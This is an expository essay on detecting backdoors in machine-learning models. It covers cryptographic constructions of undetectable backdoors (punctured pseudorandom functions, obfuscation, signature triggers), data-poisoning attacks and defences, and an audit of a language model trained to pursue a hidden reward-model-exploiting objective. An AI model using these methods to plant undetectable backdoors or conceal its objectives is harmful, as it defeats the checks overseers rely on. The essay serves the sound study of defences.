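Once multiplied out, the formula contains the term x₁x₂…x₃₉, which equals 1 for only one random input in 550 billion. A defender who saw the formula in this form would have no difficulty, so Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defence might rewrite the formula before testing it, but they give no general procedure. Multiplying out every bracket would be impractical, because a product of 40 two-term brackets expands into about a trillion terms.

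Whether some other method works for formulas appears to be an open question as of late 2026. Polynomial-size formulas compute the same functions as polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth, in which the longest chain of gates grows only like log n. A defender with unlimited time can defend them, because their VC dimension is polynomial. Michael Kearns and Valiant showed that relearning them in polynomial time is impossible in general if it is hard to compute cube roots modulo a product of two large unknown primes. There could still be a faster defence that does not learn, like the depth test, or an attack like the one that Christiano and colleagues prove possible for polynomial-size circuits with no limit on depth.

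## Obfuscated circuits and the defender who holds the key

A Boolean circuit is like a formula, except that a gate's output may feed into any number of later gates. Polynomial-size circuits can compute anything a fast program can on inputs of a fixed length, and ARC notes that they are essentially as expressive as neural networks. These circuits have polynomial VC dimension, so a defender with unlimited time wins the game whenever ε is small enough. Christiano and colleagues prove that, if two cryptographic assumptions hold, a defender limited to polynomial time can do no better than guess.

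Their attack resembles the one on lookup tables, where a table of random labels looked just as random after the attacker flipped one. A polynomial-size circuit is too small to store a table with an entry for every n-bit string, but it can imitate one.

### Pseudorandom functions and punctured keys

A pseudorandom function C_K uses a short random key K to imitate a table of independent coin tosses. For inputs of 128 bits, the table would have about 3 × 10³⁸ entries, while the key might have only 128 bits. A polynomial-time test without K cannot distinguish the outputs of C_K from real coin tosses, whichever inputs it tries.

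In 1986, Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali published a way to build such functions. It starts from a pseudorandom generator G, a fast function that stretches n random bits into 2n bits that no fast test can distinguish from 2n coin tosses. Applying G to K gives a left half K₀ and a right half K₁. Applying G to K₀ gives K₀₀ and K₀₁, and applying G to each new string in the same way builds a binary tree. To compute C_K(x), one follows the bits of x from the top of the tree, going left for 0 and right for 1, and outputs the first bit of the string at the bottom. Both G and C_K exist if one-way functions do.

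Puncturing the key at a string x\* means replacing K with a weaker key that computes C_K everywhere except at x\*. Cryptographers noticed in 2013 that the tree makes this easy. Suppose inputs have two bits and x\* is 10. The punctured key then consists of K₀ and K₁₁. K₀ gives the answers for 00 and 01, and K₁₁ gives the answer for 11. The missing string K₁₀ still looks random to anyone who has only the other two, so the answer at 10 looks like a fresh coin toss. For n-bit inputs, the punctured key contains n strings, one for each branch off the path to x\*.

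A punctured key of this kind doesn't hide x\*, because anyone can see which branch is missing. An attacker who delivered it openly would reveal the trigger.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it still works but is hard to understand. Ideally, reading the rewritten program would be no more useful than running it. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program, and proposed a weaker goal called indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO.

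Alkis Kalavasis, Amin Karbasi and colleagues formally define the obfuscator in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* as a fast randomised algorithm that turns a circuit into another with the same output on every input. If two circuits have the same size and behaviour, no polynomial-time test can determine which of them the obfuscator started from. For example, "x and y" and "not (not-x or not-y)" always give the same output. Padding the shorter circuit with idle gates until the sizes match makes their obfuscated versions indistinguishable to any such test.

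With unlimited time, an obfuscator could make two circuits of the same size and behaviour identical by listing all circuits of that size in a fixed order and returning the first one with the right behaviour. No one knows how to find that circuit quickly, so iO makes the two results hard to tell apart but not identical. It gives no guarantee for two circuits that differ on even a single input.

In 2021, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai constructed an indistinguishability obfuscator from assumptions cryptographers had already studied, including one about very simple pseudorandom generators and one about a problem in the algebraic groups behind some elliptic-curve cryptography. A large quantum computer could solve the group problem, but nobody knows a fast quantum algorithm for the lattice problems behind the cosine backdoor. The attack on circuits therefore needs considerably stronger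 assumptions than the signature check, which needs only one-way functions. ARC suggests that a pseudorandom function whose punctured keys hide the missing point might replace obfuscation, but gives no proof.

### A circuit with one wrong answer

Suppose the bank wants to check half of its applications by hand without any customer being able to predict which half. Each application carries a random 128-bit number, and Snoogle supplies a circuit that takes this number as input and outputs 1 for "check" or 0 for "don't check".

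Snoogle draws a random key K and obfuscates the circuit for C_K. The result is the original function f. Then chance picks the trigger x\*, the number of an application whose owner offers a bribe. Snoogle punctures K at x\* and writes a new circuit:

- If the input is not x\*, compute the answer with the punctured key.
- If the input is x\*, output the stored bit 1 − C_K(x\*).

Snoogle obfuscates this circuit too, and the result is f\*. It differs from f on one string in 2¹²⁸, so the attack is valid even for ε = 2⁻¹²⁸. (The game requires Snoogle to reverse the answer whichever way it went. A customer whom the bank was never going to check would have wasted the bribe.)

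Snoogle needs both tools. Without obfuscation, the bank could read x\* in the code. If Snoogle obfuscated the circuit but left the whole key inside it, iO's guarantee would not apply directly, because the honest and altered circuits give different outputs on x\*.

### From the honest circuit to the altered one

In the game, the defender receives either f with a fresh random input x or f\* with the trigger x\*. The proof connects these two cases through a third circuit f̃. Snoogle never delivers f̃, which exists only in the argument. It is an obfuscation of the same two-case program as f\*, but with the correct bit C_K(x\*) stored at x\*. The chain is

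(f, x) ≈ (f, x\*) ≈ (f̃, x\*) ≈ (f\*, x\*),

where ≈ means that no polynomial-time test can tell the two sides apart.

From (f, x) to (f, x\*), nothing changes. Snoogle fixed f before chance picked the trigger, so x\* is simply another random input.

The programs f and f̃ behave identically but compute their answers differently. One computes every answer from K, while the other computes all but one from the punctured key and stores the remaining answer. If Snoogle pads them to the same size, iO guarantees that their obfuscated forms are indistinguishable. The guarantee covers every such pair of circuits, so it still holds when the defender knows x\*.

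f̃ and f\* differ only in the stored bit. Suppose a defender could tell them apart. Then someone who had x\*, the punctured key and a bit that was either C_K(x\*) or a coin toss could use her to test which it was. He would store the bit in the two-case program, obfuscate it and give her the result. A coin toss gives the wrong bit half the time, so his advantage would be half of hers. But C_K(x\*) is supposed to look like a coin toss even to someone with the punctured key, so her advantage must be negligible. This step also needs the obfuscator to be fast, since he has to run it himself.

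The gaps between successive steps add up. If no test had an advantage greater than 2⁻⁴⁰ against either the obfuscator or the punctured key, the two ends of the chain would differ by at most 2⁻⁴⁰ + 2 · 2⁻⁴⁰. The defender's chance of winning would then exceed one half by at most about 1.4 × 10⁻¹².

The theorem states that, for any polynomial p, no polynomial-time defender wins with probability at least ½ + 1/p(n) once n is large enough. She does barely better than guessing, even with every gate of the circuit, the suspect input and as many further inputs as she can process. Earlier constructions had already defeated static detection for some models, and this one defeats run-time detection as well.

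Relearning and voting fails because the answers to other inputs give the defender no usable information about the answer at x\*, so each vote is no better than a random guess. A defender with unlimited time could try every possible key until she found one that agreed with the circuit on a thousand random inputs. That key would almost certainly be K, and she could use it to win.

The theorem is about the worst functions in a very large class. C_K looks like noise, and a bank could not use it to predict who will repay a loan. So the theorem rules out a fast defence that works for all circuits, but a fast defence may still exist for particular kinds, such as small decision trees.

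### Comparing the answer with the key

Christiano and colleagues observe that the defender could easily detect the trigger if she had the unpunctured key K. She would compute C_K(x′) for the input x′ she received, accept if it matched the circuit's output, and reject otherwise.

In a toy version with two-bit inputs, the table has only four entries, so the key K can be the table itself, written as four random bits. In this example, K is 1011 and the trigger is 10.

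| Input | Answer from K | Original f | Altered f\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A defender without the key who receives the altered circuit sees the table 1001 and the input 10. An honest round produces the same view when K is 1001 and the random input is 10, which has probability 1/16 · 1/4 = 1/64. A backdoored round produces it when K is 1011 and the trigger is 10, which also has probability 1/64. The two explanations are equally likely, so she can only guess.

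With the key, the defender wins every round. She looks up 10 and finds that the answer should be 1, but the circuit outputs 0, so she rejects. In an honest round with input 01, for example, the key and the circuit both give 0, so she accepts.

At full size she also wins every round, with one evaluation of C_K each time. A 128-bit string raises her chance of winning from about one half to certainty, while the game, the circuits and the attacker stay the same. Many other comparisons between defenders also change what the attacker may do. This one is the clearest formal example of the gap between having a finished object and knowing how somebody made it.

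It holds for this attacker, but Christiano and colleagues don't prove that every attack on circuits leaves behind a secret of this kind. They also don't rule out that an attacker who expected the bank to obtain K could choose a different attack.

The key works because it is a compact description of the original function, f. A clean copy would serve the bank equally well, since f and the delivered circuit disagree on x′ exactly when the round is backdoored. The usefulness of any other kind of record therefore depends on whether the defender can use it to work out what the untampered model would have output.

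K is a string of random coins. Seeing the coins did not help the bank with the cosine network, because it could already read most of them in the finished model, but here the obfuscator hides them. The bank can also check a key that Snoogle hands over by testing it on a hundred random inputs. A false key would normally give the wrong answer on about half of all inputs, so the test would almost certainly expose it. The test could fail if the pseudorandom function had two keys that give the same output on nearly all inputs, which the definition does not rule out.

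### Seeing the attacker's whole computation

Christiano and colleagues call for research on games in which the defender has more information about how the function was constructed. ARC's post proposes one such game, in which the defender can see the attacker's "computational trace", a record of every step the attacker's program takes. Neither the paper nor the post analyses this variant or raises the difficulties that follow, which suggest that the rules would need some care.

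Read literally, the variant is too easy for the defender. The attacker has to use x\* to build f\*, so a full trace of that work contains x\*. The defender can check whether her input matches the x\* in the trace without looking at the circuit. She would be wrong only if a random honest input equaled x\*, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ.

Deleting x\* from the trace would not be enough, because the tree-based punctured key reveals it. The rules could instead reveal only the part of the trace from before the trigger was chosen at random. But that part contains the original function f, and a defender who has f has already won. The problem would be interesting only if the attacker's computation never explicitly contained the trigger or the original function.

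The variant can also be too hard. Suppose Snoogle gets the circuit from a subcontractor, who draws K, learns x\* and sends back one obfuscated file. Whether the file contains f or f\*, Snoogle's own trace shows only that it received a file and passed it on. The trace therefore adds nothing to the finished circuit, and by the theorem the bank can again only guess. The cosine network had the same problem when the record started after the company had drawn the coins. To help, the trace has to go back to when somebody drew K.

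The existing rules do not specify when that moment occurs. Christiano and colleagues note that their attacker is shorthand for the requirement that the defence work against every possible choice of functions. Because it is not a particular algorithm, it has no computation to record. A version with traces would have to define the attacker as a program and specify what it may start with. If it may start with arbitrary data, that could include obfuscated programs with keys inside them.

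As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a formal treatment of this variant. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) studies a related game and compares it with this one. In its game, the distribution is fixed and the attacker chooses particular inputs instead of leaving them to chance. The paper also uses cryptography to construct an attack that rules out any defence. But the defender in its game does not learn how the attacker worked.

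Kaneko comes closer by restricting how a secret rule can get into the model. If the rule affects training only through the labels of poisoned examples, then the training procedure is a way to learn the rule, because anyone can run it on labelled examples and see which inputs activate the finished model. So poisoning cannot install a trigger rule that is too hard to learn, such as a pseudorandom function. The attack on circuits avoids this limit because Snoogle writes the function directly.

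Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and a secret list of weights determined which ones were triggers. In one version, the weights picked out a single position, and the input was a trigger if the number there was at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the backdoored models separated new triggers from other inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and a defender with the same number of labelled examples reached 85–93%. In the other version, all 16 weights were random, and the input was a trigger if the weighted sum, modulo 1,024, was at least 512. Both the models and the defender then scored 48–51%, no better than guessing. The backdoored models still classified 82–87% of their training examples correctly because they had memorised examples without learning the rule.

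With only 16 numbers, the second rule is hard for gradient descent but may not be hard for a specialised attack, so the experiment illustrates the theorem more than it tests cryptographic security.

### Obfuscated neural networks

The circuits in the game compute noise, and each altered circuit is wrong on one random input. Kalavasis and colleagues use obfuscation to plant a more useful backdoor, which works on every input of an ordinary trained network. They assume that the company always obfuscates its models before releasing them. In this "honest obfuscated pipeline", the company trains a network, converts it into a Boolean circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network.

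The conversion rounds each input coordinate to k binary digits. If the network's output never changes by more than L times the change in the input, this rounding alters the output by at most L/2ᵏ. With L = 10 and k = 32, that is about two billionths.

A dishonest company adds one step just before the obfuscation. It draws a random seed s\* and a pair of signature keys, and adds a branch to the circuit. The branch reads the input's last digits as a seed s followed by a signature. If G(s) = G(s\*) and the signature is valid for the leading digits, the circuit outputs whatever the company wants. Otherwise it outputs what the trained network would.

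To make a trigger, the company writes s\* and a signature into the last digits of an input's coordinates, which changes each coordinate only slightly. A 784-pixel picture, for example, can hold a 128-bit seed and a 512-bit signature in its pixels' lowest bits. Customers who have seen some triggers can't make new ones, as with the signature check that Goldwasser and colleagues add to a model.

The circuit stores G(s\*), not s\*. Suppose it stored a random 256-bit string instead. G turns 128-bit seeds into 256-bit strings, so it can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings. The chance that any seed produces the stored string is therefore at most 2⁻¹²⁸. The branch would almost certainly never activate, in which case the circuit would behave exactly like the clean one. By iO, the obfuscated versions of these two circuits are indistinguishable. Since no fast test can distinguish G(s\*)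 from a random string, the backdoored network is indistinguishable from both.

Kalavasis and colleagues explain why they could not use just any hard puzzle in place of G. For any fixed puzzle with a solution, some test has that solution built in, even if nobody knows which test it is. The company therefore has to draw its puzzle at random from a family that is hard on average.

The version for language models hides the seed in the wording of the prompt, because text has no low-order digits. The delivered program contains an honest model and a malicious one, and the seed switches between them. This version has no signature, so anyone who extracts the seed from one prompt can use it in others.

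The guarantee covers only static detection. At run time, the bank could replace the last digits of every input with random ones before running the network. This would destroy the seed and the signature, and if L is small, it would hardly change the answer on an honest input. The bank would have to overwrite at least as many digits as the company uses, and if the company uses important digits, overwriting them would also change the answers on honest inputs.

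Bogdanov and colleagues raise the main objection, which is that the honest models must be obfuscated too. A bank that had ordered an ordinary network would notice the obfuscation at once, even though it couldn't tell whether the network contained a backdoor.

Kalavasis and colleagues acknowledge the restriction and consider it unlikely that anyone could plant a backdoor that is undetectable from the weights after arbitrary training. They argue that companies have reasons to obfuscate, such as protecting trade secrets and private training data. These reasons are real but matter less to a buyer who wants to inspect the model, because an obfuscated network is nearly useless for that purpose. The objection is weaker against the theorem about circuits, because in that game the attacker may choose any original function in the class, including an obfuscated one. One of ARC's other proposed variants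 would require the original function to be learned from a dataset, which might rule out obfuscated functions.

A training record would expose the extra step in the pipeline. If the bank had the trained network before obfuscation and the random coins the obfuscator used, it could repeat the remaining steps and compare the result with the delivered network, weight by weight. Any difference would show that the company had departed from the procedure. A company that wanted to keep its trained network secret could give a zero-knowledge proof that it had followed the procedure, but it could not give a valid proof for a backdoored network.

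The same comparison would show whether the audit circuit had been altered on the day it arrived. With K alone, the bank would know the correct answer for every application number but not which of the 2¹²⁸ numbers to try, and an argument like the one about G(s\*) suggests that reading the circuit wouldn't help it find the altered one. With K and the obfuscator's coins, the bank could obfuscate C_K and check whether the result matched the circuit it had received.

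## Defenders who hold the training data

So far Snoogle has either written the model or drawn the random numbers behind it. In this section the bank trains the model itself, with its own computers, code and random numbers, but buys some of the training records from other companies. An attacker can then only poison the data, by corrupting some of the training examples. This rules out backdoors that leave the data untouched, such as the one in the random starting weights.

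The bank now has the data, the training run, the random coins used in training and the source of those coins, but it has no way of knowing which training examples are clean. It also faces a much weaker attacker than Snoogle, so a successful defense here doesn't show that the same information would have protected the bank from Snoogle.

### A bound for targeted attacks

Hanneke and colleagues describe targeted attackers such as a loan applicant who tampers with a bank's training data to get his own application approved.

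The honest data S are n labelled examples drawn independently from a distribution D. The target x is drawn from the same distribution, and the attacker knows x but the bank doesn't. The attacker may replace up to ηn of the examples with anything he likes. The bank's error is the probability, over S and x, that some permitted replacement makes the trained classifier wrong on x. The limit mentioned earlier, an error proportional to the VC dimension d times η, applies if some function in the class gets every label right.

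The lookup table from the run-time game also shows why the bank can't do better here. If each of its 99 rare inputs has probability η/2, the data contain about ηn/2 examples of any one of them, usually few enough for the attacker to reverse all their labels. If he tosses a coin to decide whether to do so, the bank gets that input wrong half the time. The rare inputs have a total probability of about 50η, so the error is about 25η.

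To show that an error of this order is achievable, Hanneke and colleagues split the data into about 7ηn blocks, train one classifier on each, and let the classifiers vote. If the attacker may replace ten of a million examples, this gives 70 blocks of about 14,000 examples each. The attacker can spoil at most ten classifiers, so he can swing the vote only if at least 25 of the 70 would have been wrong without him. For a class with d = 100, the 1994 learning method from the run-time defence produces classifiers that are each wrong on at most 0.7% of inputs. By Markov's inequality, 25 or more are wrong together on at most 2% of inputs. Smaller blocks would make each classifier less accurate, while larger blocks would mean fewer classifiers, so the ten that the attacker can spoil would be a larger share of the vote.

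Collecting ten times as much data does not improve this guarantee if the attacker still controls the same share of it. But if the attacker can place only ten examples, their share η shrinks as the dataset grows, and so does the guaranteed error.

Real loan data are harder to handle because no rule predicts every repayment. Hanneke and colleagues show that if the best function in the class has error OPT, then on some distributions a small amount of poisoning forces any deterministic learner to an error of about 2·OPT or more. So if the best rule misjudges one loan in ten, the bank may have to accept errors on one targeted application in five. Hanneke and colleagues' voting method keeps the error below a constant multiple of OPT plus a term proportional to dη.

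### Splitting the records and taking a vote

VC bounds give little information about neural networks, but voting can protect them too. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives a guarantee for each prediction without assuming anything about the data or the class of models.

The bank sorts its records into k groups with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns each record into a number. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values. A record's group depends only on that record, so inserting a new one doesn't move the others. The bank then trains one classifier per group and takes the most common answer. Inserting or deleting a record changes only one group, and therefore at most one vote.

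Suppose there are 11 groups and the classifiers vote 8 to 3 to refuse an application. An attacker who inserted one record could have changed the count from 9 to 2, or from 7 to 4. With two records he could have moved it by two votes, but refusal would still have won on clean data, by at least 6 to 5. With three, the honest result might have been 5 to 6. The bank can therefore be certain that two inserted or deleted records did not decide the matter. In general, the number of changes that a prediction tolerates is

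⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2⌋,

with a small correction for how the bank breaks ties. Altering an existing record counts as a deletion and an insertion, since the altered version may land in a different group. A tolerance of two therefore covers only one altered record.

The argument holds only if the unaffected classifiers are exactly the same with or without the poison. Levine and Feizi ensure this by sorting the examples in each group before training and fixing the random seed, so that each classifier depends only on its group's contents.

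On MNIST, a set of 60,000 small pictures of handwritten digits, the defence could guarantee the predictions for at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions or deletions. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 colour photographs in ten categories, it could do so against only nine. The difference comes from how much data each classifier needs. Tolerating 500 changes takes a margin of 1,000 votes, and so at least 1,000 classifiers. On MNIST, each would train on about 60 images, which is enough to learn something about digits but would hardly be enough to learn to tell cats from dogs. When the attacker can only change labels, every classifier can safely learn from all the unlabelled pictures, and the defence tolerates more than 300 label changes on CIFAR-10.

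The bound of Hanneke and colleagues applies to targets from the ordinary distribution, but a backdoor's trigger may be an input that never occurs naturally. *Deep Partition Aggregation* covers this case because its guarantee holds for any input. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the vote stops a backdoor only if the trigger would have failed on a model trained on clean data, because the guarantee is that poisoning didn't change the answer, and the answer from clean data may also be wrong.

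A cleverer scheme than partitioning and voting might tolerate more poisoned examples, but perhaps not many more. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes, roughly, that if a correct prediction requires n clean examples, no learner with N examples can withstand more than about N/n poisoned ones. If the conjecture is true, partitioning and voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the classifiers learn from as few examples as possible.

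### Poisoned examples as outliers

A vote among weak classifiers is a poor substitute for one good model. The bank may prefer to find the poisoned records, delete them and train on the rest. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed the following procedure:

1. Train a network on all the data, including any poisoned examples.
2. For each label, collect the representations of the examples with that label, meaning the lists of numbers that a late layer of the network computes from them.
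3. Subtract the average representation, and find the direction v along which the rest varies most.
4. Score each example by the square of its component along v.
5. Delete the examples with the highest scores and train again from scratch.

If a fraction ε of the examples with some label are poisoned, and their average representation differs from the clean average by a vector Δ, the poison adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance in the direction of Δ. When this is large compared with the ordinary variance, the direction of greatest variance, v, will point roughly along Δ, and the poisoned examples will have the highest scores. Tran and colleagues prove that a threshold along v separates nearly all of the poisoned examples from nearly all of the clean ones if ‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the largest variance that either group has in any direction. For ε = 5%, this condition requires the two averages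 to be at least about 11σ apart.

Training creates this gap, which is absent from the raw pixels, because a trigger predicts its label very reliably and the network learns to amplify it. The amplification that makes the backdoor work therefore also makes it detectable. But the bank needs the poisoned examples to score them, so someone who holds only the finished model cannot use this defence.

In experiments on CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 marked images to the 5,000 images of one category. In one case, they labelled marked aeroplanes as birds. After training with 500 of these images, the network classified 89.8% of marked aeroplanes as birds. The procedure removed all but seven of the 500, and the retrained network made the mistake 1.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned data. With 250 marked images, the procedure missed 57, but the error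 rate still fell to 2%. In many of the other cases, it removed every poisoned image.

The procedure requires an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, and it deletes one and a half times that number from every category. With a limit of 250 and ten categories, it deletes 3,750 images, of which at least 3,500 are clean. The deletions did little harm to accuracy, but the deletion of an image is weak evidence that someone tampered with it.

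Other researchers soon found attacks that leave no such gap. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the test flagged 135 of 800 images as suspicious, and in most trials none of the 100 poisoned images was among them. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues reimplemented the procedure and had mixed results even with attacks that relabel the marked images, the kind it was designed for. In one of these, with 5% of the training set poisoned, the undefended network classified 10.7% of triggered images correctly, and cleaning the data raised this only to 13.3%. For an attack that kept the original labels, cleaning raised accuracy on triggered images from 41.9% to 85.6%.

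Recent work builds on the method. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models that process program code, where every attack tested succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% of the data poisoned. For medical images, *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) flags an example only if it has a high spectral score and falls in the smaller of two clusters. Splitting data into two clusters can produce a smaller one even when the data is clean, so the combined method ignores any smaller cluster that contains more than 35% of its category. According to the paper, this reduces false alarms on clean data but does not eliminate them.

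Language models need a different test, because their training examples seldom come with a handful of labels. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, examine the gradient that each fine-tuning example produces in the model's last layer. This gradient is a matrix, and its singular values measure how strongly it acts along each of its main directions. Zhao and colleagues take the 16 largest, scale them to add up to 1, and compute their entropy,

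H = −(Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ) / log 16.

H is 0 if a single direction accounts for the whole gradient and 1 if all 16 directions are equally strong. Poisoned examples tend to have a higher H than clean ones. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to each poisoned example training the model on both the ordinary task and the response to the trigger.

The tests used a model with 7 billion parameters, four sets of questions, four attacks and, by default, one poisoned example in ten. The attacks succeeded between 50% and 99.5% of the time without a defence, and never after filtering. The filter caught every poisoned example, but on one of the question sets more than 40% of the examples it removed were clean. Every poisoned answer included an invitation to click on the same link, and a subtler change to the answers might leave a fainter trace in the gradients.

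### Two hundred and fifty documents

One poisoned example in ten is a high proportion. Language models first learn from enormous collections of public text, and an attacker can contribute only a tiny part of that text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that this can be enough to plant a backdoor.

"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" describes experiments on 72 language models trained from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger models were trained on proportionally more text. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the text, measured in tokens (words or fragments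 of words). Smaller experiments, with a backdoor that switched the language from English to German and with poisoned fine-tuning data, also showed that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share. Further training on clean text weakened the language-switching backdoor only slowly.

In the theory of targeted poisoning, a fixed number of bad examples becomes less dangerous as the dataset grows, at least for a learner that predicts by voting. Ordinary training has no such guarantee, and in these experiments the additional clean text gave no protection.

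To guarantee an answer by voting, a developer would have to train much smaller models. Withstanding 250 inserted documents requires a margin of 500 votes, and so at least 500 models. Dividing the 260 billion tokens of the largest runs among them leaves 520 million tokens each. By the rule that Souly and colleagues used, 20 tokens per parameter, that is the right amount for a model with 26 million parameters instead of 13 billion. A much smaller ensemble might still make the attack modestly harder. With three models, the attacker would have to corrupt two, which could take 500 documents instead of 250.

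Filtering is harder when poisoned examples are rare. Suppose 250 documents are poisoned in a collection of 155 million, or about 260 billion tokens. If the proportion were the same among the examples with one label, the theorem about spectral signatures would require a gap of about 1,900σ between the averages of the clean and poisoned examples. Zhao and colleagues tested their filter on proportions down to 1%, which is still thousands of times higher. On the question set with many false alarms, it removed roughly 9% of the clean examples. At that rate, it would discard 14 million clean documents from the collection to catch the 250 poisoned ones. A developer could perhaps do without that much text. But the filter would discard about as many documents if none were poisoned, so the developer could not tell from its alarms whether there had been an attack.

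### Planted triggers and natural patterns

Suppose the bank notices that every applicant in its data who works for a certain small company was approved. Somebody may have inserted these records so that anyone who names the company gets a loan. Or the company may guarantee its employees' debts, in which case the model ought to learn the pattern. The records could be identical in both cases.

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nothing distinguishes a backdoor from a natural feature. They support this with examples instead of a theorem. In one, they pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The labels remained correct and the pictures were fairly plausible, but a model trained on them tended to classify any picture with an added hat as a cat. In another, adding a tennis ball to a picture of something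 else can make models trained on the unaltered ImageNet classify it as a tennis ball. Khaddaj and colleagues say the ball would count as a backdoor by most definitions, although no one planted it.

Every defence must therefore rely on an assumption, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. Spectral signatures rely on poisoned examples standing apart in the network's representations. Other defences rely on the trigger being small, or on the trigger being no help to the model in learning clean examples. The guarantee in *Deep Partition Aggregation* requires no assumption, but the method is useful only if the important patterns are common enough to appear in every group.

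Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. For a feature φ, let g(k) be the average output, on a new example with the feature, of models whose training data contained exactly k such examples. The output here measures how strongly the model favours the example's label. The strength of the feature is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

A backdoor works only if g rises from a low value to a high one over a small number of examples, so g must be steep somewhere. If some natural feature were stronger, an attacker could use it as a more effective trigger, and a defender would have no reason to single out the planted one.

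To find the strongest feature, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, estimated how much each training image affected the prediction for every other, and searched for groups of images that strongly supported one another. They then deleted the 10% of images that appeared most often in these groups. This worked against all eight attacks they tried, with at least 83% of triggered images classified correctly afterwards. In most cases, ordinary accuracy fell by about two to three percentage points.

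In one of the eight, the method failed at first because there were so many poisoned images that half of them already produced the full effect. Adding another made no difference, so the measured strength was zero. Khaddaj and colleagues solved this by training on random 30% subsets and deleting a fifth of the images instead of a tenth. They could diagnose the problem because they knew which images were poisoned, which a real defender would not know.

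The bank could learn more about the small company by finding out where the records came from. If they all arrived last month from one data broker, and the company has never heard of the applicants, the bank has good reason to be suspicious. The values themselves could have an honest or a dishonest origin, like the random coins of the cosine network, so the bank needs evidence of how somebody produced them.

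### Detection as a hypothesis test

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem based on a similar argument. Clean records come from a distribution P₀ and poisoned ones from another distribution P_b. With equal probability, either the training data are all clean or each of the N records is poisoned with probability γ. The detector must determine which case holds, with an error probability of at most α, for every pair of distributions whose total variation distance is at least 1 − β. With β = 0.001, the two distributions hardly overlap.

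Four detectors differ in what they have access to. The first has the finished model and some additional clean records. The second has the training data in place of the model. The third has the training data and knows P₀ exactly, and the fourth also knows P_b. If the number of possible records is infinite, each of the first three does no better than guessing against some pair of distributions. A detector that must work against every attack therefore needs more than the training data.

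If there are only |X| possible records, the third detector needs at least about

N ≈ √(β |X| ln(1/(2α)))

of them. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, a loan form that allows 10¹² different labelled records would require about 40,000, which a bank might well have. For CIFAR-10 the number is around 10³⁶⁹⁷. These are minimum requirements, and the number that Pichler and colleagues prove to be sufficient is far larger, more than 10²⁵ for the loan form.

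The square root comes from the birthday problem. For example, honest records might be uniformly random, and the attacker might replace all of them with random records from a secret thousandth of the possibilities. If no record repeats, the detector receives a list of distinct random records in both cases and can't tell them apart. Repeats become likely only when N approaches the square root of the size of the secret set.

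Detection is much easier for someone who knows the secret set, even if only 1% of the records are poisoned. About one in 1,000 honest records would fall into the set by chance, compared with about 11 in 1,000 records from the tampered data. A defender who holds the key K to the obfuscated circuit is in a similar position, since in both cases knowing what the attacker chose makes a hopeless problem simple.

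The theorem shows only that no detector handles every possible attack, so it should not discourage the bank too much. Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still work in particular situations. Their definition also doesn't require the poison to have any effect, so a secret set of ordinary, correctly labeled records counts as a backdoor even if the trained model behaves normally.

The attack does have a real effect in one small example. The detector reduces each labelled point to one number and checks whether these numbers have the expected distribution. The attacker knows this rule, so he reverses the labels and moves the points so that the distribution stays the same. Poisoning about half of 150 points changed the decision boundary without triggering the detector. A different detector might have caught this attack, but the attacker could then have adapted to that one.

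Pichler and colleagues also complain that almost all published defences are tested only on backdoored models, without reporting how often they flag a clean one. The bank would want to know that rate before accusing a supplier.

### An audit of a hidden objective

All of this evidence concerns automatic tests. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published by Samuel Marks and colleagues in 2025, describes an experiment with human investigators. The researchers trained a language model to do whatever it predicted would score highly with a reward model, a program that grades a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on documents that described errors in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of those errors. It also exploited others that the second stage had never rewarded.

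Four teams then looked for anything wrong with the model, without knowing its objective or how the model had acquired it. The three teams that had both the weights and the training data discovered the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The successful teams' techniques included searching the training data, provoking the model into revealing behaviour, and using sparse autoencoders, which break down a network's internal activity into components that are easier to interpret.

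This result is encouraging for defenders with a training record, but it is only weak evidence that the training data made the difference. If access had been irrelevant and exactly one team was bound to fail, there was still a one in four chance that it would be the fourth. The three successful teams also had both the weights and the data, while the fourth had neither, so their success can't be credited to the data alone. The bank can already read its model's weights, so a fair comparison for it would be between teams with only the weights and teams with both.

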